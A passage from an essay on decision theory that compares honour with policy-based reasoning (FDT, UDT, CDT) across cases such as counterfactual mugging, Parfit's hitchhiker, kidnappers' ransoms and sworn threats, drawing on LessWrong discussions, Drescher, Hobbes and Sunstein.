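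Leong accepted this for future muggings, but he was asking about someone who meets Omega today and has never considered the matter. Demski replied that everyone brings some relevant experience to a decision, and that if someone really had none, any choice would be reasonable. He accepted that a person might refuse a few muggings before learning to pay. He also warned that many details of his argument fail for reasoners with limited powers, which had made him pessimistic about theories like UDT, though he still thought it right to pay.

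Demski's argument from reflection gives people a good reason to decide now that they will pay, but little reason to pay if they never decided. Honour gives those people no reason either, because they made no promise. The argument would be just as good if nobody had ever felt bound by a promise. The story about the hand makes paying seem less absurd, but Demski's conclusion doesn't depend on it.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

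Leong was eventually persuaded by a different thought experiment, which he and another LessWrong user found independently. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega tosses a coin, announces the result and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays out $10,000 if it predicts that the person would also have paid on the other result. There are four possible policies:

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
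|---|---|---|
| Pay on either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads, the woman is $100 better off refusing, whatever she would have done on tails, and the same reasoning applies if it lands tails. So someone who treats her conduct on the other result as fixed never pays and gets nothing, while someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the woman who sees heads and the same woman if she had seen tails.

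In the original mugging, people who pay do better only on average, and a person who has seen tails can say she doesn't care about the average. That reply doesn't work here, because payers come out ahead whether the coin lands heads or tails. Leong concludes that one should judge whole policies rather than single acts, and that it is sometimes wrong to ignore possibilities one knows to be false.

A commenter replied that one could consistently pay here and refuse in the original mugging, where paying brings the woman nothing in the actual world. Here, she would use the same reasoning whether the coin landed heads or tails, so if she pays on heads, she would almost certainly have paid on tails. Omega will have predicted this, and she will get $10,000 in the actual world. She is paying for her own benefit, much as if she left the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and she needn't care about anyone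 who saw tails.

Leong agreed that paying in the new case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the old one. He later suggested weakening the link between the two decisions by charging $200 on tails, so that someone who reasoned consistently might still pay on one result and not on the other. This probably wouldn't change much, because a woman who would pay $100 to get $10,000 would presumably pay $200 as well.

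The new case therefore removes one reason for refusing the mugger, that possibilities known to be false never matter. It leaves the reason most people would give, that paying should benefit the person who pays. People's sense of honour doesn't depend on such a benefit either, since they expect a gambler to settle a lost bet that did him no good, but the gambler agreed to the bet and the mugger's target agreed to nothing.

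### Drescher's reciprocity without influence

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher reached a similar view before Nesov did. He later noted in a forum comment that the book discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent should leave the $1,000 even though the large box is empty. But the book's main argument about ethics concerns the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with two people who can't affect each other's choices.

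Drescher asks each player to consider that the other faces the same problem and is reasoning about it too. If refusing to cooperate is the right conclusion for her, it is the right conclusion for him. Her cooperation can't cause his, but if they reason alike, the two go together, and she can treat her own cooperation as a means to his. Drescher calls this a subjunctive link between means and end. As Clark explains in his 2006 review of *Good and Real*, Drescher generalises the argument into a rational basis for the golden rule and for Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. (Clark admits that the argument hadn't become intuitive to him on a first reading.)

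If it worked, this would extend a policy reasoner's obligations a long way past promises. A selfish person would have a reason to help a stranger who had never heard of her. The requirement is demanding, though. Let helping cost her $c$, and let the other player's help be worth $B$ to her. If he helps with probability $k$ when she does and $b$ when she doesn't, she should help only if

$$k-b > \frac{c}{B}$$

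Helping costs her $c$ whether or not he helps, unlike someone who keeps a promise only after others have trusted her. If helping costs her $20 and his help is worth $100, helping is worthwhile only if he is more than 20 percentage points likelier to help when she helps than when she doesn't. Two copies of one person would easily meet this condition, but it is demanding for two strangers, and, as with the landlord's tenants, a correlation between their characters isn't enough.

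Two people who follow the same decision theory may still be too different to cooperate. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a 2022 post, argues that the usual form of FDT doesn't reliably lead two agents to cooperate when their procedures are similar but not identical. Each agent imagines changing the output of her own procedure, but it is unclear how much the other's output would change with it. The post recommends that each agent instead ask how probable the other's cooperation is, given her own.

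Douglas Hofstadter calls cooperation between sufficiently similar reasoners superrationality. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, takes the idea seriously and credits Drescher with the most thorough account he knows of. But he thinks the case for superrationality between people on Earth is quite weak, and his own argument requires a universe large enough to contain a great many similar reasoners.

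People often behave as Drescher's conclusion recommends. Someone who hands in a lost wallet may well think about how she would feel if it were hers. She is unlikely to ask how closely other people's reasoning resembles her own, and many people would hand it in even in a town they thought was full of thieves. Her conduct fits the golden rule better than it fits the reason Drescher gives for it.

### Past selves and the dead

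Old vows fall between the hitchhiker's promise and Omega's bet. The person who made the vow did exist, unlike the woman who saw heads, but may no longer have a say. The essay *What We Owe the Past* argues that people have obligations to their earlier selves. Its author, Austin, was confirmed as a Catholic at 17, which committed him to an hour of Mass every Sunday for life. At 27 his relationship with the church is more complicated, but he still goes about 95% to 98% of the time. He partly enjoys it, and he also thinks that ignoring the values he held at 17 would be "a kind of murder". He hopes that at 37 he will respect the commitments he is making now.

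An editor of the essay thought "murder" was a very strong word and suggested seeing it as a trade instead. At each age, a person honours the strong commitments of their earlier years, up to a point, and can then expect their later self to honour their present ones. Austin liked this and said similar thinking was part of his motive.

Policy reasoning supports such a trade when the earlier self did something because of what he expected the later one to do. Greene's runner, for example, goes out only if she expects to stop after three laps. Austin, at 17, does not seem to have done anything for his older self in the expectation that his older self would keep going to Mass. Going now may well make him more likely to keep his vows at 37, but a CDT agent would count that too, since it is an effect of going.

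Hobbes thought that a man bound only to himself isn't bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes. A commenter made a more practical objection. If Alex vows at 20 to give monthly to a charity that installs water pumps, and learns at 30 that the charity does more harm than good, surely he should stop. Policy reasoning supports this, because the best vow at 20 would have included an exception for such a case. It is much less clear what policy reasoning implies when someone's values have changed, and not only his information. At 17, Austin might have wanted to keep attending Mass even if he lost his faith. Telling him to follow the policy that looked best beforehand doesn't settle whether to judge that policy by his old values or his new ones.

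The essay also argues for duties to dead strangers, which commenters disagreed about sharply. One said he owed the past nothing, since it can inform his decisions but can't oblige him. Another answered that people in the past were more likely to take his preferences into account if they expected him to honour theirs. He wasn't sure how much this should affect his decisions, but he doubted that the answer was "nothing". His argument has the same weakness as the one about shoplifting and low prices, since his own policy made no difference to how people in 1900 behaved. That weakness doesn't apply when a grandmother leaves her house to a grandson because she expects him to look after the garden, since she has judged him in particular.

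A third commenter imagined that a friend who is out of town asks you to mow an old neighbour's lawn, and you agree. Your friend will never find out whether you did it and, unexpectedly, will die tomorrow. The commenter couldn't see why that should affect whether you ought to mow the lawn today, and most people would probably agree. In this case, though, you made a promise. Someone else in the discussion held that, inheritances aside, the wishes of the dead oblige us only if they would have obliged us while the person was alive. Parents can't oblige their child to become an accountant by asking, whether or not they have since died.

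## Do these intuitions tell us about rational choice, or only about what people value?

Demski's story about the sacrificed hand makes paying Omega seem less absurd by appealing to something people already feel. Other arguments for policy reasoning also start from a case where most people would keep their word, such as paying the driver, and are used to support the same choice in a case where hardly anyone feels bound. Whether this is legitimate depends on whether the feeling is evidence about rational choice or only about what people value.

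### Two stories with the same payoffs

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure. The table shows what the agent ends up with in each problem, where "help" means the lift or the million in the large box.

| What happens | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She gets help and gives up the $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
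| She gets help and keeps the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She gets no help | $0 | $1,000 |

Each figure on the right is $1,000 higher than the one beside it, because an agent who finds the large box empty can still take the smaller sum. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change what any of these theories recommends, so the payoffs are equivalent.

The forecasts are also equivalent if travellers know what they will do. A traveller who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay could convince a driver who detects only lies, but not the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that their agents are clever enough to foresee their own choices.

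They attribute the difference to framing, including the moral overtones of the first story, and so distrust the intuitions. But the framing is as much a reason to distrust the intuition about the driver as the one about the boxes. Shortly before, they had pointed out that refusing to pay the driver, as their rivals' theories recommend, strikes many people as irrational. If that reaction comes from the framing, it is poor evidence against those theories.

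Those who appeal to these intuitions also have arguments that don't rely on them. Besides the argument from success, they point out that a follower of evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because seeing the money would lead her to take both. Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects information to make her worse off.

The promise is also a doubtful example of framing. In a framing effect, people judge the same facts differently depending on the description, as when surgery with a 90% survival rate sounds better than surgery with a 10% death rate. The promise changes the facts, and the payoffs still match only because the dollar figures are supposed to include any dislike of breaking it.

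We can stipulate that paying the fare leaves someone worse off overall, even counting how much she minds breaking her word, but this is hard to imagine. A reader who would find breaking her word as bad as losing $1,500 should picture a fare of $2,500, so that paying still leaves her $1,000 worse off. Probably few readers do this. If they picture a fare of $1,000 and still mind breaking their word as much as they really do, they are judging a case in which paying is the better option, and causal decision theory (CDT) recommends it too.

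### Yudkowsky's earlier appeal to intuition

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, trusted intuition more. He claims in the abstract that his theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT), "implements correct human intuitions" about two puzzles. One is Newcomb's problem with a closed box. The other involves a gene that makes people chew gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death from 99% to 89% for people with the gene and from 11% to 8% for everyone else. People who chew gum die more often, but only because more of them have the gene, so they have no reason to stop. Yudkowsky's theory recommends leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and chewing the gum.

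People disagree about Newcomb's problem, so no theory could match everybody's intuitions. Yudkowsky needs a reason beyond intuition to call some of them correct. He offers several, including that in many problems, agents who follow rival theories would choose to imitate agents who follow his if they could.

Yudkowsky avoids a common version of the gum puzzle that uses smoking, because smoking really does cause cancer and people reasoning about an imaginary case often fall back on what they know about the real one. By that standard, the hitchhiker case is a poor test of intuitions about prediction, since readers already have firm views about promises.

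He also quotes Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. Nozick said one should be wary of trying to settle an unclear case by producing a similar case that is clear and challenging the other side to find a relevant difference. Even if nobody can find one, the challenger still has to explain why only one of the cases is clear. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the hitchhiker's case is clear because she would be betraying someone who saved her life. But if that is what makes her case clear, it can't make the case of the boxes any clearer, because there is nobody to betray.

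Yudkowsky tests whether two problems are alike by asking whether a CDT agent would want to bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but would see no point in binding herself to avoid gum. She would also bind herself to pay the driver, so by this test the hitchhiker and transparent-box problems are alike. This is a good test of whether someone's forecast depends on what she will do, but it isn't designed to detect a promise.

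### Barta's two explanations

Silas Barta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* compares two explanations of why a rescued traveller would pay. In his version of the case, Omega rescues only those who will later give it one cent. The traveller's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much she values them, may give weight to Omega's gain as well as her own. Or she may value only her own gain, but choose in a way that gets people rescued in such situations.

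The payment can't show which is true. Economists infer what people value from what they choose, but to do so they have to assume something about how people choose. If the traveller is a CDT agent, her payment shows that something about paying is worth more than a cent to her. If she uses policy reasoning, it may show only that her life is worth more than a cent to her.

Barta prefers the selfish explanation because he thinks it assumes less. Anyone who has been through the test must have a way of choosing that passes it, so he counts this as part of both explanations, and concern for Omega as an extra assumption. He argues likewise that a selfish parent whose way of choosing had survived natural selection would look after her children just as a loving one does. He claims only that caring about family and friends leads to the same acts as self-interest combined with a good decision theory,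 not that people don't care.

Barta's selfish explanation probably doesn't assume less than its rival. The rescue shows only that the traveller would pay, and she might do so because she values Omega's gain. His explanation doesn't assume that she values this, but it does require an unusual decision theory. When a commenter complained that he had never specified one, Barta replied that the reasoning behind the payment doesn't matter. The traveller might feel honour-bound or grateful, fear hellfire, or just like giving money to beings such as Omega. Most of these reasons depend on what she values or wants to avoid, so his reply allows the rival explanation that she pays because of her values.

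Barta's better argument is that explaining each such choice by a new value leads to a long and arbitrary list of values, while a single way of choosing could cover all the cases. In his version of the story, the traveller and Omega never speak, so the list would have to include a wish to keep "a promise that was never received".

This would be a strong argument if people often gave up something substantial where there was no promise and nobody to thank, but his one-cent story doesn't show that they would. He made the price very low so that readers would feel the pull to pay, but at that price even slight gratitude is enough to explain the pull.

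### What would tell the explanations apart

Changing the story is more useful than arguing about which explanation is simpler. The commenter who proposed an "honor" module, a built-in dislike of breaking promises, pointed out that one can compare what a driver gets from people who promised with what she gets from people who didn't. The table adds two other changes. When the money goes elsewhere, the driver gets nothing from it, but she still rescues only people she expects to pay.

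| Why the traveller pays | The fare goes to a company she despises | The driver rescues everyone | She made no promise, but the driver predicted her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about the driver | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays |
| She dislikes breaking her word | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| She is selfish and uses policy reasoning | Pays | Keeps the money | Pays |

The experiments on promises fit the middle row best, because online workers mostly paid even though everyone who promised got the bonus. If people were mainly motivated by policy reasoning, promises should matter less than they do, and whether anybody was making a forecast should matter more.

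Another test would be to vary how much the lift is worth. Suppose breaking her word is as bad for a woman as losing $5,000. She will then pay a promised $1,000 whether the lift saved her life or just spared her a $200 taxi fare. A selfish policy reasoner would pay for the rescue but not for the $200 lift. In practice the difference would be less sharp, because people feel more grateful for larger favours and may feel guiltier about betraying someone who did them one.

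### The values reply

A defender of CDT can accept all of this, because CDT also tells a traveller to pay if she dislikes breaking her word enough.

Schwarz makes the general point in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a prisoner and her clone. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses, since this shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. But suppose she minds the clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if she is silent too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten in total either way. Silence is never worse and may be much better, so she stays silent while still following CDT.

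Schwarz adds that an agent of this kind would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. She would therefore pay a driver she cared about and take the extra $1,000 from the predictor, the combination that puzzled Yudkowsky and Soares. The values reply explains this combination without treating either judgement as a mistake.

However, as a commenter under Barta's essay pointed out, one can always invent a utility function that fits what somebody did, so we may learn very little by calling a choice "utility-maximising". The values reply therefore needs separate evidence that people have the value in question. There is some for promises, since people mention their obligation when asked why they paid, and those who cheat report feeling worse.

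A promise may not work like a value at all. Another commenter thought people treat a promise as what Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on what they may do rather than one consideration to weigh against others. The "honor" commenter answered that he had rarely met anyone who would keep a promise if the stakes were high enough. That supports treating the dislike of breaking a promise as large but finite.

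More importantly, the reply can explain why decent people find it obvious that the traveller should pay, but it can't settle whether a selfish traveller who refuses has made a mistake. Schwarz says of a similar disagreement about blackmail that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also points out that the standard theories rest partly on theorems that derive the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on preferences, not only on intuitions about cases. Defenders of those theories would still have these arguments if we stopped trusting such intuitions.

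Drescher offers a way to reverse the values reply. In a passage that Barta quotes, he suggests that people often fail to recognise a non-causal link between an act and a goal, and experience it as a sense that others simply deserve good treatment, or bad treatment in the case of revenge. On this view, "I owe it to her" is how responding to such a link feels.

Barta finds support for this in a dissertation by Joshua Greene, who is not the Greene of *Rationality and Success*. It describes experiments in which people defended a moral judgement by citing a bad consequence that the experimenters had designed the cases to exclude. People kept to their judgement anyway and said they just knew the act was wrong. Joshua Greene takes this as a sign that they rely too much on poor intuitions. Barta replies that someone responding correctly to a non-causal link would also have no future benefit to cite.

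Someone who just dislikes breaking her word can refuse to do it without expecting anything bad to follow. The finding is therefore compatible with a mistake, a value or a grasp of non-causal links.

### Loyalty to one's past self

The proposal to treat policy reasoning as cooperation with one's past self would take these verdicts out of decision theory. The traveller in town can agree that keeping the money would be rational and still pay, because she has committed herself to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, and refusing would let down her past self. Decision theory would cover which acts are rational, and a separate subject would cover which commitments are worth making, including commitments to act irrationally. Nobody would have to claim that her choice in town affects whether the driver rescued her.

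A CDT agent could agree that such a commitment is worth making for the future, but would see no gain in extending it to forecasts already made. If the traveller first hears of the idea in town, after the ride, she gains nothing by applying her new commitment to the driver who brought her there.

The proposal also changes whom she owes. An honourable traveller thinks she owes the money to the driver, who could tell her to keep it. If she owes it to her past self, it is unclear who could release her. With the transparent boxes, she would be leaving $1,000 behind out of loyalty to a past self who may never have thought about predictors. Some people care about this kind of loyalty, as Austin's weekly attendance at Mass suggests, but somebody who doesn't would need a further reason to pay. In this respect the proposal resembles the values reply, with loyalty to oneself replacing honesty towards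 the driver.

### When a shortcut is evidence

Both sides can agree that honour is often a shortcut, but they disagree about whether judgements reached by a shortcut can support a theory of rational choice.

On questions of fact, we can check a mental shortcut against the correct answer. In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein (2013) describes a well-known finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People guess that four pages of a novel contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, because words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. The guess must be wrong, since every word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its second-to-last letter, and there is no room for dispute once someone points this out.

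Sunstein considers whether moral rules that hold regardless of consequences could be shortcuts of this kind, standing in for a judgement about what has the best consequences. Some research links such rules to quick, emotional thinking. He thinks this may give people a reason to re-examine their firmest moral reactions. But it can't show that those reactions are wrong, because that would take a moral argument, not just facts about how people think.

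The same caution applies to honour, which may be right about what to do even if the feeling is quick and emotional. Honour's agreement with policy reasoning in everyday cases is little evidence that policy reasoning is the correct theory, because reputations are at stake in those cases and rival theories usually give the same answers.

Perhaps we could learn more from cases where the shortcut fails. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) replies to his critics that one can identify moral errors without taking a contentious moral view. This seems right about some promises. Almost anyone would say that a man makes a mistake if he leaves an injured stranger by the road because he has promised to meet a friend for lunch. But because almost everyone agrees about this case, it doesn't help us choose between CDT and policy reasoning. In the disputed cases, such as a selfish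 traveller at the cash machine, people disagree about whether paying is an error at all.

Koehler and Gershoff (2005) raise a similar problem about betrayal. They accept that people often use moral shortcuts, but disagree with Sunstein about when one of them misfires. They think it may be reasonable to avoid a safety product because it might betray its user by causing the kind of harm it should prevent. If someone cares about not being betrayed as well as about staying safe, counting only injuries leaves out part of what she wants. Similarly, losing money doesn't prove that an honourable traveller made a mistake.

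Another reply to Sunstein, *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), distinguishes shortcuts from moral rules, which may begin as automatic reactions but which people maintain deliberately. Honour fits this description fairly well. Someone who sees the mistake about "ing" drops her answer at once, but a person who learns that her promise will cost her $50 may still think she ought to keep it. Her considered view is better evidence of what she values than a passing reaction would be, but it isn't evidence that a selfish person should keep such a promise.

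### Greene's suspicion of the opposite intuition

Preston Greene thinks the intuition on the other side, that one should do whatever has the best effects from now on, is also a shortcut. Greene compares it to people's preference for car routes that begin by heading towards their destination. In one experiment, a majority preferred such a route even though it was 50% longer than another. This preference works well for most journeys, but it misleads people who would save time by first driving away from their destination to reach a motorway.

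In most situations, the act with the best effects from now on is also part of the best policy. The act's effects are easy to picture, whereas judging a policy takes some knowledge of its history and probabilities. Greene concludes that judging acts only by their effects from now on would seem compelling even if it were sometimes wrong.

He illustrates this with a case from Parfit. Two people share an island, and neither can hide their dispositions. One of them has a bomb and always carries out her threats, so she can force the other to work for her. Her victim escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. One day she forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Parfit thinks refusing would clearly be irrational.

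Greene objects that the story dwells on a very unlikely outcome. In his retelling, thousands of people who ignore threats live in freedom and one dies, while everyone who gives in spends a lifetime in slavery. Suppose that freedom is worth 100, slavery 1 and death 0, and that one in a thousand of those who ignore threats dies. Ignoring threats is then worth 99.9 on average and giving in is worth 1. Greene thinks Parfit's verdict loses much of its appeal once people see these proportions.

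Greene is also suspicious of how emotion affects such cases. Broome thinks the shepherd shouldn't hand over the lamb once the flock is safe, and he offered to convince doubters by replacing the sheep with children and the wolf with a killer. Greene takes this as a sign that the intuition depends on how horrible the act is. If it came from a general principle about ignoring the past, making the act more horrible shouldn't matter.

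These are good reasons to distrust vivid cases, but they apply to the hitchhiker too. Her story also gets much of its force from a horrible act, cheating someone who saved her life. The comparison with car journeys also has an important flaw. A driver who wants to arrive sooner can use a clock to find out that she chose the wrong route, but the man with the coconut may know all the probabilities and still ask why the thousands of outcomes in which nobody threatens him should matter now that somebody has. Greene would answer that people who reason like this man end up as slaves, but that is the argument from success again, which doesn't rely on intuitions.

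Yudkowsky and Soares put some trust in human shortcuts. Part of their theory is unfinished, but they take comfort in the fact that people can often tell when others are predicting them and can think about how their own conduct bears on those predictions. Honour could be part of this ability, but the experiments on promises haven't shown that honour depends on whether anyone could have predicted the promiser.

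## Where do honour and policy reasoning give different answers?

If honour doesn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted the promiser, an honourable person and a selfish policy reasoner should sometimes disagree about what to do. In his 2008 essay *Prices or Bindings?*, Yudkowsky argues that they can agree even when keeping a promise would be catastrophic, which is where one might expect them to disagree most sharply.

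### A killer's confession

The essay's title contrasts a price, at which someone would give up a principle, with a binding, which holds at any price. Knut Haukelid had a price in this sense. During the Second World War, he and three other saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, and 18 people died. Other people give up a principle for much less. A man who left bagels in offices beside an unattended cashbox found that customers paid for only 89% of them.

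The philosopher Fichte said, "I would not break my word even to save humanity." The theologian Abraham Heschel accused him of caring more about his own righteousness than about everybody else's fate. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the sense in Fichte's remark, and gives the example of a serial killer who tells a priest that he has killed six people and plans to kill more. Yudkowsky says the priest shouldn't report him, because the killer would never have come to a priest who might. Since he did come, the priest has a chance to talk him out of killing again. The killer also knows that a psychiatrist might be tempted to make an exception and report him.

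Yudkowsky then imagines a man who tells a non-religious confessor that tomorrow he will wipe out humanity with something he has made in his laboratory. Yudkowsky doesn't think it obvious that the confessor should reveal the secret, and says the logic has the same structure even when the whole world is at stake.

We can check this with some algebra. Suppose the killer would confess with probability $k$ to a priest who keeps secrets and $b$ to one who would report him. Reporting always stops him, while a priest who keeps the secret talks him out of it with probability $t$. Keeping secrets therefore prevents the murders with probability $kt$ and reporting prevents them with probability $b$, so keeping secrets is the better policy when

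$$t > \frac{b}{k}$$

The number of lives at stake doesn't appear in this condition, so Yudkowsky is right that raising that number alone makes no difference. If $k$ is 50%, $b$ is 2% and $t$ is 10%, keeping secrets prevents the murders 5% of the time and reporting prevents them 2% of the time.

But higher stakes may change the probabilities. A man about to destroy humanity has good reason to doubt anyone would keep his secret, however discreet they had been before. If this reduces $k$ to 5% and leaves $b$ at 2%, keeping secrets prevents the catastrophe only 0.5% of the time, and reporting is the better policy. Yudkowsky sees part of this difficulty, saying that the confessor would have to seem trustworthy as well as be trustworthy, and that it would be hard to match the credibility of a priest who believes God forbids him to tell.

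The argument also works only because the confession gives the priest a chance to save the very lives that are in danger. Most promises aren't like this. Suppose Fichte had promised to meet a friend for lunch and could save humanity only by staying away. The friend's trust would have gained him only a lunch, and humanity would have perished if he had kept his word. The friend would presumably still have arranged the lunch knowing that Fichte would break his promise in such an emergency.

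One reader asked what Haukelid should have done if he could only have boarded the ferry by promising not to harm it. Keeping that promise would have defeated the purpose of boarding, whereas a priest who keeps a secret can still try persuasion. Policy reasoning therefore gives Haukelid no reason to keep it, however well the crew could judge character. An honourable man might sink the ferry anyway, but he would probably feel that he had further wronged the crew by lying to them.

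### What readers made of it

MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?* reopened the essay for discussion on LessWrong. A reader, DanielLC, replied that Yudkowsky would in fact break his word to save the world. DanielLC argued that under updateless decision theory (UDT), keeping the secret is just the best chance of saving it, provided the person confessing is rational enough to foresee what the confessor will do. DanielLC found it understandable that Fichte, who had never heard of UDT, would use much the same reasoning "and call it 'honor'".

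This neatly states the claim that honour approximates policy reasoning, but nothing in Fichte's sentence shows that he was thinking about what other people could foresee. According to a later comment in the thread, he may only have meant that one should always keep promises. That would be a different rule, because someone using UDT wouldn't keep a stupid promise, and might not keep one to a person who wasn't rational enough to foresee the betrayal.

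The table compares the verdicts in five cases. The policy verdicts assume a selfish person, and the last two cases use honour in the wider sense that includes avenging insults.

| Case | Honour | Policy reasoning | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foolish promise | Keep it | Break it if keeping it costs more than the other person's trust was worth, unless the exception would damage trust elsewhere | Honour depends on having given one's word, whatever one got for it |
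| A promise extorted by a kidnapper | People disagree | Keep it, unless being known to refuse would have made the kidnapping much less likely | Many people feel that wrongdoers have no claim on them |
| A promise to someone who can't predict you | Keep it | Break it | The other person would have trusted a promise-breaker just as much |
| A threat you have sworn to carry out | Carry it out | Carry it out only if your resolve makes enough people give in | The cost falls due only when the threat has failed |
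| Revenge for an insult | Take revenge | Take revenge only if being known for it prevents more harm than it causes | The feeling persists where revenge no longer protects anyone |

### Foolish promises

Suppose a woman borrows a ladder for an afternoon and promises, without thinking, to paint the owner's house in return. She could have hired a ladder for $40, and the painting will take $2,000 worth of her time. Keeping a promise is worthwhile only if $c/B$ is below $1-b/k$, which is at most 1. Here $c/B$ is 50, so this promise wouldn't be worth keeping even if the owner were a perfect judge of character. Someone who had always followed UDT wouldn't have made it, but, as the comment in the 2012 thread points out, a person may take up UDT after making bad promises.

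Another comment objects that adding "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise would make oaths much weaker. Policy reasoning can take account of this. Suppose she makes one foolish promise a year and fifty sensible ones, each worth $1,000 to her after she has done her part. If allowing herself the exception makes people 5 percentage points less likely to trust her, she loses $2,500 a year to save $2,000, so she should paint the house. The loss would probably be smaller if she broke only promises that anybody would recognise as absurd, and the ladder's owner might well let her off.

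According to a further comment, someone who has made a stupid promise can behave stupidly by keeping it or dishonourably by breaking it, and shouldn't be surprised that neither option is attractive. Hobbes is nearly as strict in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. He says that whatever didn't stop a man from making a promise shouldn't excuse him from keeping it. In his view, if the promised act later becomes impossible, the man still owes its value or, if he can't provide that, an honest effort.

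A promise can also turn out badly without having been foolish. A farmer agrees in spring to sell his wheat for $200 a tonne, and by autumn the market price is $260. The agreement would have protected him if the price had fallen to $140, and the buyer wouldn't have offered it to a farmer he expected to sell elsewhere if the price rose. If the buyer can predict well enough which farmers would do that, policy reasoning and honour both favour delivering the wheat. A farmer who looks only at autumn prices may still feel that this promise was as foolish as the one about the ladder.

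### Promises made to a kidnapper

Hobbes thinks promises made out of fear are binding. A man who promises a ransom in return for his life has received his life, so he owes the money. Prisoners of war whose captors trust them to pay later must also pay, and a weak ruler who accepts bad terms of peace must keep them. Someone who promises money to a thief must pay it too, unless the civil law releases him.

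Hobbes gives a further reason in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, where a man in fear of death promises a thief £100 the next day. He sees no reason why a promise made from fear should be weaker than one made from greed, since both are voluntary. If fear of death cancelled promises, no peace terms would hold. He makes an exception for a promise not to defend oneself against force, which he thinks nobody can validly make.

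Part of Hobbes's argument is close to policy reasoning. He says that when a man promises something in return for a benefit he has already received, we should take him to have meant to bind himself, since otherwise "the other would not have performed his part first". Parfit's driver could say the same to the traveller. But Hobbes uses this to explain what the promise meant, and he relies on fear to get people to keep it. He recognises one other motive, a pride in appearing not to need to break one's word, which is very like honour. He thinks it is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth, power or pleasure. The online workers who returned small sums they had promised are some evidence that he was too pessimistic, at least when little money is involved.

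A policy reasoner considers two predictions that a kidnapper may make. The kidnapper releases his captive because he expects her to pay, just as the driver helps the traveller because he expects to be paid. But he may also have kidnapped her because he expected her to pay. Suppose the ransom is $100,000, death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the kidnapper can tell whether a captive would pay once free. Being kidnapped is then a tenth as bad for someone who would pay as for someone who would refuse, so refusing is the better policy only if kidnappers seize refusers less than a tenth as often as payers.

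A private person can't usually expect this, since kidnappers probably know more about her money than about her character. She should pay. A government that everybody knows will never pay might be in a different position, and so might the target of Schwarz's blackmailer, if the blackmailer chooses victims by whether they would give in. Hobbes's prisoner of war is the clearest case for paying, because no enemy captures a soldier for his honesty about ransoms.

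Many people feel that a promise made at gunpoint doesn't bind them, so a selfish policy reasoner would be more scrupulous towards kidnappers than many honourable people are. These people seem to be responding to the kidnapper's wrongdoing, which affects the policy reasoner's calculation only if refusing would have discouraged him.

### When the other person can't tell

Philosophers have long discussed a promise made on a desert island to someone who then dies, leaving the survivor as the only person who knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the case is awkward for anyone who judges acts by their results, because breaking the promise disappoints nobody. An honourable survivor would still feel bound by it.

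The policy verdict depends on why the dying man trusted her. Suppose he told her where he had buried his savings, and she promised to give half of them to his daughter. If he would have been less than half as likely to tell a promise-breaker, she should give the daughter her half. But she was the only other person on the island, and he may have felt that he had to tell somebody. If he would have told anyone who was there, a selfish policy reasoner would keep everything.

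The 2012 comments raise a difficulty for people who make this exception deliberately. One suggests that such a person will break her word to anyone not smart enough to realise that she does this. Another asks how anyone could know whether he was smart enough or only believed he was. If a good judge of character thinks there is a 30% chance that she considers him safe to cheat, he will treat her promise as at most 70% reliable. She would then lose the trust of some people she never meant to cheat. People might also find out later that she had broken her word to others.

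The encyclopedia describes a related argument by the philosopher D. H. Hodgson that if people knew everyone decided each case by its results, they would not rely on promises, because a promise would not affect what anyone did. A policy reasoner largely avoids this problem when dealing with people who can read her well and know that they can. Among people who are unsure of their own judgement, the problem gives her some reason to keep her word to everyone, as an honourable person does. That reason disappears if she can reliably identify the poor judges and hide how she treats them.

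### Threats one has sworn to carry out

A baker hears that a rival may open on his street. He threatens a price war if she does, and swears to his friends that he means it. If she stays away, he gains $10,000. A price war would cost him $30,000.

Suppose rivals give in 90% of the time to a baker who would carry out his threat and 50% of the time to one who is bluffing. Being willing to carry it out is then worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $30,000, or $6,000, and bluffing is worth $5,000. If rivals gave in to the willing baker only 80% of the time, being willing would be worth $2,000 and he should bluff. A baker who has sworn an oath probably won't notice this difference, because he will feel that he can't back down in either case.

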